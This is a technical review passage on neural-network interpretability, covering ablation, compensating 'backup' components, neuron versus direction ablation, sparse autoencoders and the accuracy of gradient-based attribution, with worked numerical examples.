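In the example with C, ablating C has no effect in the intact network, because C is already zero, but has an effect of 1 once A is removed, so its growth is 1. A unit that the network never uses would also have no effect in the intact network, but its growth would be 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. A score built from these three measurements alone therefore cannot find such a backup.

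They ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by growth. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked the heads by ordinary single ablation. To check that the result depended on which heads they had removed, they searched for other sets of three heads that did about as much damage. When they removed those instead, a backup ranked higher only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This control also removes much of the concern that zeroing heads, as they did, simply disturbs the model.

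The freezing test matters because high growth doesn't show that a component compensates. B in the opening example also has a growth of 1. With the name movers ablated, holding the eight heads with the highest growth at their intact outputs removed 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random-head figure varied a lot between runs.

The method worked less well beyond the known backups. In 12 further tests on four kinds of attention head, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the damage from freezing it. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding high-growth heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, and it worked better than adding the next most obvious candidates in five.

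All of this concerns attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has only 144. Models have far more neurons, and ablating every pair of BERT's 9,216 neurons would take more than 42 million ablations. Measuring growth takes only two ablations per candidate, but someone must first choose which components to remove, and a poor choice may leave the relevant backups inactive.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation has a single explanation. They think the components that seem to react to an ablation were already responding in proportion to the ablated component's signal. A single ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, so they varied the signal in steps.

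They work with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a(x) and a(x′) be a neuron's activations on the two inputs, m their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Writing the value v into the neuron on input x then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the intact activation, −1 is the activation from the partner input, and 0 is the midpoint between the two. Suppose the neuron's activation is 8 on x and 2 on x′, and its mean over the whole dataset is 4.

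| Value written | Dose on x | Dose on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (dataset mean) | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

On x, the mean is slightly on the opposite class's side, and zero is beyond any value the opposite class produces. On x′, zero exaggerates the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1 with roughly equal probability, so it either changes little or performs a full swap.

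When the two activations are close together, a dose can be misleadingly large. If they are 4.1 and 3.9, raising the first to 4.5 is a dose of +5, although the activation changes by only 0.4. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 for mean ablation, and such doses come from pairs on which the neuron barely distinguishes true from false.

To measure how a later component responds, they nest one intervention inside another:

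1. Set the earlier neuron to a chosen dose on x, and to the mirror-image value on x′. At a dose of 0.5 in the example, these values are 6.5 and 3.5.
2. Record how strongly the model favours the right answer on x.
3. Overwrite the later component's activation on x with its activation from the altered run on x′, and record this again.

The later component's contribution E is the difference between the two recordings. The earlier neuron has the same dose in both, so its own direct effect on the answer cancels out. Ahmad and colleagues report that, for doses between −1 and +1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

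E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution without the earlier neuron's signal, and γ is how much the contribution depends on that signal. If own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, where λ = 1, so it works against the right answer. It contributes nothing at a dose of 0.5, +0.5 at a dose of 0, and +1.5 after a full swap. Its weights and its response to its input are the same throughout.

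An ordinary ablation sets the earlier neuron to the same constant on both inputs, so the neuron no longer distinguishes them. Ahmad and colleagues work out that, if the line is exact, the later component's contribution is then just "own", whatever the constant. In the example, it goes from −0.5 to +0.5. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the component's contribution had changed sign to compensate for the ablation. One also can't find the component's contribution under zero ablation by reading the line at −1.67, because the line describes mirrored doses.

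### A few neurons behind a true/false verdict

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models released in 2024. They gave each model pairs of short factual statements, one true and one false, and asked whether each statement was true. They kept the pairs that the model judged correctly on both versions, which left 478 to 598 per model. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons and swapped their activations between the true and the false version. The margin in the table is the logits for the right verdict minus those for the wrong one, summed over both versions.

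| Model | Core neurons | Margin, intact | Margin after swap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

They conclude that the core carries more than half of the verdict, but measured against a swap of every activation, it carries about a quarter. The effect is still remarkably large for one or two neurons, but a swap both deletes information and inserts evidence for the wrong answer, which is called spoofing. Swapping every activation in Llama would turn its margin from 7.78 into −7.78, a drop of 15.56. Swapping the core neuron lowers the margin by 4.11, which is 26% of that drop. For the other models the figure is 27 or 28%. This fits with the margin staying positive in all four models after the core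 is swapped.

Ahmad and colleagues chose later components whose output weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false", "fake" or "genuine", so the sample is not random. Each component is a direction, and most are single neurons. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

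The strongest counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that promotes the word "wrong". Its contribution rises from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 after the core swap. That change of 3.2 is substantial compared with the 5.1 by which the swap lowers the margin. The featured counterweight in Llama rises by only 0.14, from −0.10 to +0.04, while the swap lowers the margin by 4.1. So a component can follow the law closely and still offset almost none of the damage.

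The models with two core neurons also show why it helps to ablate candidate neurons together. At low doses, changing both core neurons affected the later directions more than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. When only one was changed, the other still carried part of the signal.

### Was the compensation there all along?

The shape of the response is the best evidence for the claim. A backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions by running the model at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. They saw similar responses in versions of the models without instruction training, so instruction training doesn't create them.

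They also found that slopes tend to be steeper where a later direction's input weights line up with the core's output weights. The rank correlation between alignment and steepness ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models, which suggests that the connection is built into the trained network. But alignment was about as closely related to a direction's contribution in the intact model, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

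The test makes a sudden switch unlikely for most of these directions, but it gives weaker support for a straight line. On the held-out doses, a slightly curved line through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, measured against the uncertainty of the data. The curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes. Almost any smooth curve would have predicted the held-out doses reasonably well, since they lay between the original ones.

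In GPT-2 small, they varied the signal of two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that McDougall and colleagues (2024) had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest, −0.13, belonged to a backup head. The suppressing head has less to suppress when the name movers write the right name less strongly, which could be part of the reason so much of the margin survived in Gong and colleagues' experiment even with the backups frozen.

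A negative slope means only that a head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens. The head doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together add 0.57 to the margin before any ablation. As a group, then, they support the right name a little in the intact model and more after the ablation. They are not inactive beforehand, as the word "backup" suggests, or working against the name movers, as "counterweight" suggests.

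The claim of a single explanation is weakest for LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that LayerNorm's rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights they checked. But they tested swaps, which replace one signal with another and needn't shrink the residual stream. They acknowledge that the result doesn't carry over to deletions, where the stream can shrink and rescaling has a real effect. Gong and colleagues used deletions. When they kept LayerNorm's scale fixed, the known backups retained about 80% of their growth, so rescaling may have produced the other 20%.

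Rushing and Nanda's view that compensation has several causes therefore still seems right for ordinary ablations. Ahmad and colleagues add a good explanation for a large part of the compensation and for why it looked so noisy. The same ablation gives different inputs different doses, so the response varies even if the underlying connection doesn't. In GPT-2 small, replacing one name mover's activation with its mean put 40% of the input pairs outside the range where the law holds, compared with 8% for another name mover.

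Three of the ten heads did not follow the law. Two of them, both known backups, showed no measurable response to the two name movers. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the suppressing head. The third head had therefore probably been responding through the suppressing head.

The law may not describe components in general. The directions were chosen for their link to words about truth, so they are more likely than others to respond to a neuron that signals truth, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays would probably differ in another sample. Apart from the test on GPT-2 small, the evidence comes from one task and was measured only at the position where the model gives its verdict. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond a full swap, and in most of the others the response levelled off. Ahmad and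 colleagues also say they haven't ruled out components that do nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

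## Should the test remove a neuron or a direction?

Most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues measured were single neurons, and the rest were directions that run across several neurons. The formula for overwriting a direction covers both. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, writes it as

h′ = h − ((h · u) − m) u

Here m is the replacement value for the projection of the activations h onto the direction u. Suppose h = (3, 4), u = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 1. The projection is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is 4 more than m, so the formula subtracts 4u = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons have changed, and the projection is now 1.

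If u is (1, 0) instead, the projection is the first neuron's activation, 3. The formula subtracts 2 from it and leaves (1, 4). Ablating a neuron is therefore the case where u lies along a coordinate axis. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 such axes and infinitely many other directions, so preferring the axes requires a reason.

### Where single neurons are special

One reason to treat neurons differently from other directions is that the nonlinear function after the weights acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's axes changes what the layer computes. Suppose two neurons compute the sums 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

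The activations inside a transformer's MLP layer have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats one set of axes differently from all others. This is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a privileged basis encourages features, the properties of the input that a network represents, to line up with its axes.

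The residual stream has no such built-in axes. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, and get exactly the same output. (Normalization layers often give each coordinate its own learned scale, but one can first move those scales into the next weight matrix.) So there is no more reason to treat the 17th coordinate of the residual stream as a meaningful part than to treat a randomly chosen direction as one.

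A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on AlexNet suggests some alignment, since ablating a single unit usually hurt the worst-hit class more than ablating a random direction did.

### Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works if only a few features are present at a time. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated features.

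Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. Wheels produce the activations (3, 1), faces produce (1, 3) and text produces (2, 2). Later layers measure each feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. The table shows how much of each feature remains after each of two ablations that use zero as the replacement value.

| Feature | Activations | Left after ablating neuron 1 | Left after ablating the wheel direction |
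|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | (3, 1) | 10% | 0% |
| Faces | (1, 3) | 90% | 64% |
| Text | (2, 2) | 50% | 20% |

If f is the direction of a feature, scaled to length one, the share that remains is

1 − (u · f)²

Ablating the neuron weakens all three features and removes none of them. Ablating the wheel direction removes the wheel feature completely, but also weakens the other two features because their directions overlap with it. In large layers, the overlaps can be much smaller. For two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, (u · f)² averages 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

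Ablating a direction can also produce activations that zeroing a neuron never would. Removing the wheel direction changes the activations for a face from (1, 3) to (−0.8, 2.4), and a ReLU neuron can't output −0.8.

Real neurons seem to respond to mixtures. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. If a neuron is named after the images that activate it most, most of its importance score may therefore come from other inputs.

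### Ways to choose a direction

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction along which activations vary most over a dataset. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the earlier components. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) uses these components as features because neurons carry redundant information and one feature may be spread over several neurons.

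PCA assumes that the directions worth studying are at right angles to each other, but features in superposition can't all be. It also treats directions with high variance as important, though they may have no effect on later layers. Like representative substitution, it depends on the arbitrary scale of ReLU units, because scaling a unit up turns the principal components towards it.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested PCA on artificial edge filters that differed in frequency, orientation and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed orientation. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require directions to be at right angles to each other, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed orientation because it has this requirement, though they judged each result by looking at synthesised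 images.

Another approach is to average the activations under two conditions and take the direction from one average to the other. This assumes that the two sets of inputs differ only in the property of interest. Armstrong's experiment comes very close to meeting this assumption. He asked language models two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No", so that the two conversations differed by a single token (a word or piece of a word). He then measured how far this shifted the second answer. The direction was the average difference between the residual streams at that token.

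He then set the projection onto this direction to its average on ordinary text, at every position and across a band of layers. In 19 instruction-tuned models, this left between −3% and 15% of the shift. Ablating a random direction left between 75% and 106%.

The random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it barely overlaps with anything the model uses. A direction with similar variance would be a stronger one. Armstrong also checked for side effects, which were severe in one model. In Gemma-2-27B, ablating the tested direction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1,440%. Many models have very large activations at the first token of the text, and when he left that token unablated, the rise was 10%. The direction had overlapped with something the model needs to predict any text.

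A probe's weights also give a direction, although a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used ablation to test a probe's direction in a one-layer transformer that predicts which brackets may come next in a string. The probe predicted how many brackets of one type were still open. Removing the probe's main direction from the model's final hidden state reduced the share of strings the model got entirely right to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

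This is good evidence that the output layer reads the direction. Singh also concludes that there was no other encoding to partly compensate for the loss. But only the output layer ran after the ablation, so the test couldn't detect compensation by the rest of the transformer.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activations x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

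The vector b is a constant, each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i is the strength of feature i on the input. The autoencoder computes each strength from a weighted sum of the activations followed by a nonlinear function. It usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions, and training pushes it to use only a few at a time. To ablate feature i, one replaces its strength with m:

x′ = x − (f_i − m) d_i

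Setting a feature's strength to zero in an autoencoder is different from ablating its direction d_i. In the layer that represents wheels, faces and text, an ideal autoencoder would give the wheel feature a strength of 0 on a picture of a face, so setting it to zero would change nothing. Ablating the wheel direction would remove 36% of the layer's representation of the face.

The method assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. A trained autoencoder also leaves an error, the part of x it fails to rebuild, which the network may use. Arora and colleagues point to two other known faults, in which training splits one concept across several features or a specific feature absorbs cases that belong to a more general one. A learned feature can therefore be as mixed as a neuron.

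### Neurons and principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components as ways of describing AlexNet. In the network's first fully connected layer, the top 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share.

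Principal components were guaranteed to do best in this comparison, because no other set of 42 orthogonal directions can capture more variance. But the size of the gap means that the neurons in this layer are strongly correlated, so many of them carry overlapping information.

In an ablation test, Dey and colleagues removed components and neurons cumulatively, starting with those of highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons. However, the top components contain more of the variance than the same number of neurons, so removing them changes the activations more. Comparing ablations that remove equal amounts of variance would show whether components matter more per unit of variance.

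They also tested whether people can interpret the directions. For each principal component or neuron, 22 participants saw two rows of images, one ordered from low to high activation and one shuffled, and had to pick the row with a coherent progression. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The task only measures whether people can see a gradual change, which doesn't require knowing what the change represents in the network.

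These results are about descriptions of a whole layer. A network may need thousands of neurons to account for all the variation in its activations but use only a few of them for a particular task.

### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues looked for such small sets in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, for instance by continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They paired each example with a version in which the subject changed from plural to singular or the reverse. They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs per pattern to find the circuits and 40 to test them.

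They built circuits from five kinds of parts: MLP activations (the neurons inside each MLP layer), MLP outputs (the 4,096 numbers that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream), attention layer outputs, coordinates of the residual stream, and SAE features. For each kind, they ranked the parts by attribution, which estimates the effect of an ablation from gradients, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

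To test a circuit, they set every part of the same kind outside it to its mean. Let D be the average logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit intact − D with everything ablated) / (D of the full model − D with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the other parts intact. The ideal score on the same scale is then 0, which would mean that nothing outside the circuit can perform the task.

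At similar scores, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better attribution method, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to score close to perfect on both tests. The neuron circuits were also about as small as circuits of SAE features, although many researchers had turned to SAEs because they expected neurons to be a poor basis.

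Arora and colleagues think the privileged basis explains the gap between activations and outputs. To see how it could, suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and adds 4 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the residual stream. Keeping its contribution takes one number in the list of activations but four in the list of outputs, where each coordinate is 2. In Llama, a neuron can write to all 4,096 coordinates. The attribution scores fit this account. The scores of MLP activations were more spread out than those of outputs, with more extreme values, so fewer of them added up to the same effect.

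The advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma-2-2B (again by a factor of about 100), in Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama when the examples used to find the circuit had no partners. So there is fairly strong evidence that MLP neurons are a good basis for finding small circuits on this task.

The test gives less evidence about any one of the 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the neurons as a set, so any one neuron may have substitutes in the set or depend on other neurons in it. They also counted a neuron separately at each position in the text, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. They did not ablate the attention layers, which could still move information between words.

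The replacement value matters here too, because the means come from examples of the task and so preserve whatever all the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons mainly supply the difference between singular and plural. The rest of the network may still be needed to write a sentence at all.

Finding a small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has a single meaning. One neuron that acts just before the verb has high activations on the English word "it" and strongly negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. (Llama's neurons, unlike those with a ReLU, can have large negative activations.) Another has negative activations on plural English subjects and, less consistently, positive activations on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "can". Both neurons could help with English agreement and do other things in other contexts.

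For single neurons, the better evidence comes from a different task. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used attribution to find 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. They multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capitals of other states.

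A factor of −4 can push neurons far outside their normal range, so these changes are weak evidence of what the model relies on. But one neuron in the group for saying a capital had a large effect with factors between 0 (zero ablation) and 2. Changing it alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. So a single neuron can have a large and understandable effect, at least for one type of question.

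### Effects through a dormant pathway

There are more directions to choose from than neurons, so there are more ways to be misled. One way to test a direction is to patch it, which means replacing the activation's projection onto that direction with the projection from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change a network's output in the expected way even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

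Patching a direction has the expected effect only if the activation along it differs between the two inputs and changing that activation changes the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. The disconnected part varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, while the dormant part can change the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. Patching their sum uses the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to a value it never normally has.

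Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden units. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3 = x

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units equally, the projection rises from 0.71 to 3.54. This adds 2 to both units, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit's activation from the run on x = 5 also gives an output of 5.

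Mean ablation is misleading in the same way. If x averages 3, setting the projection to its mean changes the activations for x = 1 to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3. The output becomes 3 for every other x too, so the direction appears to carry all the network's information about its input. But replacing either of the direction's two units with its own mean doesn't change the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The name movers depend on a signal from earlier heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. An MLP layer sits between the two sets of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The team applied distributed alignment search (DAS) both to this layer's activations and to the residual stream just after it. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent until patching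 it changes the output as intended.

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. Changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later, so a direction can easily have a disconnected part. The table gives the fall in the margin between the right name and the wrong one. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

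| What they patched | Fall in margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

When Makelov and colleagues patched one direction in the MLP layer, they removed almost half of the margin, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it. Most of the effect also disappeared when they patched only the part of the direction that the output weights read. One would expect both results from a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, by contrast, patching the trained direction and patching the whole stream both had large effects, and they consider the trained direction there a faithful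 representation of the signal.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions are part of how a network represents information, and that a good method should find them.

They first argue that the test of patching only the readable part would also reject sound directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit obviously carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that the output weights read, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that they ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the readable part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion under this test.

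This result depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues scale it to length one before patching, as the formula requires. Wu and colleagues say that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite. At length one, the readable part is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives 5, so the third unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its readable part points the same way. With a single output, every direction that affects it has the same readable part, so this network can't show whether the test works. The readable parts can differ in GPT-2's MLP layer, which has 768 outputs.

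Their broader point is stronger. Earlier layers can make activations vary along dimensions that later layers ignore. A direction that faithfully describes a signal will usually include some of those dimensions, so finding that part of a direction is disconnected from later layers does not prove an illusion.

The roles of the directions also depend on the axes used to describe the network. With different axes, the network with three units can be described as copying x twice and subtracting it once (x − x + x), with the suspicious direction carrying one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial in this example, but they find it implausible that in real models nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain a pair of signals that cancel out.

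Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments, in which only 4.2% of answers flipped. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS had reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They also warn, fairly, that a percentage fall in the margin can look large when the starting margin is small. Here the average margin started at about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

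When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, and patching the MLP activations flipped 4%. The two teams largely agree on the measurements and on where the signal is, but they disagree about whether the partial effect in the MLP layer reveals hidden structure or was created by the patch. The small effect of patching the whole layer is good reason to doubt that the 46.7% measures how much the network ordinarily depends on that direction.

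In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object to this, arguing that many directions could produce a single chosen answer and that a direction should be trained on many examples and tested on others. Their objection applies to any trained direction. DAS finds a direction in GPT-2's MLP layer by adjusting 3,072 numbers until the output changes, whereas someone testing single neurons has only 3,072 candidates. A large effect is therefore less surprising for a trained direction than for a neuron chosen before the test.

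## How reliable are importance scores in language models?

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Ablating each one separately on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs of the model, or 16 days at 100 runs per second, for a single task. Researchers therefore usually score neurons with gradient-based attribution and run ablations only on a short list of candidates.

Attribution can be badly wrong about individual components. Real ablations can also mislead when a neuron's effect is smaller than rounding errors or when the code overwrites the wrong numbers.

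### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one neuron's activation a, with later layers computing as usual. Replacing a with a′ changes the measure by Δ = M(a′) − M(a). The gradient M′(a) is the slope of M at the original activation. If M were a straight line, the change would be the distance moved times the slope, which gives the first-order estimate:

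Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · M′(a)

With zero as the replacement value, this is −a · M′(a). When a′ comes from another input, researchers call the method attribution patching. It is fast because a single backward pass, which works from the output towards the input, calculates the slope for every neuron. A pair of inputs needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, as Jafari, Eberle and colleagues note in *RelP* (2025).

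The first-order estimate fails when M curves between a and a′. Suppose M(a) = a / (1 + a), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A neuron with an activation of 3 gives M = 0.75, so setting it to zero lowers M by 0.75. But the slope is 1/(1 + a)², which is 1/16 at a = 3, so the estimated change is −3/16, or about −0.19. The estimate is a quarter of the true change because the curve is nearly flat at 3.

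Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, uses the average slope between a and a′ instead:

Δ = (a′ − a) · (average of M′ between a and a′)

For one neuron this is exact, because slope times distance, added up over many tiny steps, is the total change. Even three steps give a close estimate in the example. The slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.44, and their average of 0.23 gives an estimate of −0.69.

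Moving each neuron along its own path takes several backward passes per neuron, which is more work than ablating it. The version that Arora and colleagues used takes only 10 backward passes because it moves many neurons together. The scores then add up to the effect of ablating all those neurons at once, but each score may no longer match the effect of ablating that neuron alone. Suppose two neurons are both at 1 and the output is their product. Moving both to zero together gives each a score of −0.5, although ablating either one alone lowers the output by 1.

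RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. In the example, a/(1 + a) is a times 1/(1 + a), and this multiplier is 1/4 when a is 3. Freezing the multiplier at 1/4 makes the slope 1/4, so the estimate for zero ablation is −3/4, which is exact. In a transformer, RelP freezes the number by which each normalization layer divides and the multiplier inside each neuron's activation function. Arora and colleagues also freeze the attention weights, which Jafari and colleagues did not freeze in their experiments.

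The MLP layers in many recent models multiply two signals that both depend on the input. If the signals are 3x and 2x, their product is 6x². At x = 1 the product is 6 but its slope is 12, so a gradient-based estimate of the drop from removing x is 12, twice the actual drop. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at every such multiplication.

The frozen multiplier was exact in the example only because the replacement value was zero. The table also includes two other changes to the same neuron.

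| Method | From 3 to 0 | From 3 to 1 | From 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| First-order estimate | −0.19 | −0.13 | +3 |
| Average slope, three steps | −0.69 | −0.25 | +0.69 |
| RelP | −0.75 | −0.5 | +3 |

If we restore the activation from 0 to 3, both one-pass methods overestimate the effect fourfold, because they take the slope or the multiplier at 0, where the curve is steepest. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP in this direction to estimate the effect of copying clean activations into a corrupted run.

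### How well the estimates match real ablations

Jafari and colleagues compared both one-pass methods with real patching on 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table shows the correlation between estimated and measured effects for four of their eight models, which date from 2019 to 2024.

| Model | MLP outputs, first-order | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, first-order | Attention outputs, RelP |
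|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

For the MLP layers of GPT-2 large, the first-order estimates were almost unrelated to the real effects, while RelP's estimates correlated strongly with them. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, RelP accounted for less than 40% of the variation in the real effects. These results are for the outputs of whole layers, so they don't measure how accurate either method is for a single neuron.

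In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared first-order estimates with real effects for the five components with the largest real effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. It was 15% to 22% on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. For the factual prompts, they replaced a word with a random one instead of swapping names, which may have moved the activations further and made the estimates worse.

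They also asked where the error comes from. An obvious suspect is the neuron's own activation function, but its curvature was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Most of the bending happens in later layers. Zhang and Wang therefore add a term for the curvature of the whole network:

Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · M′(a) + ½ (a′ − a)² · M″(a)

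In the example with a/(1 + a), this correction improves the estimate for zero ablation from −0.19 to −0.33, still less than half of the true −0.75. Applying the correction in several small steps helps more. With five steps, the error on GPT-2 small's name sentences fell from 18% to 3%. A single step can overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought the error down to 18%.

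On factual recall, no method reduced the error much. In Pythia-410M, the error was 69% for the plain estimate and 64% for integrated gradients with 10 steps. This small improvement is surprising because Zhang and Wang changed one attention head at a time, and the average slope along a single head's path should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Either 10 steps were far too few or something else makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

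The correction reduced the error for MLP neuron activations by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that the output responds almost linearly to those activations, but a small reduction does not show that the error was small to begin with.

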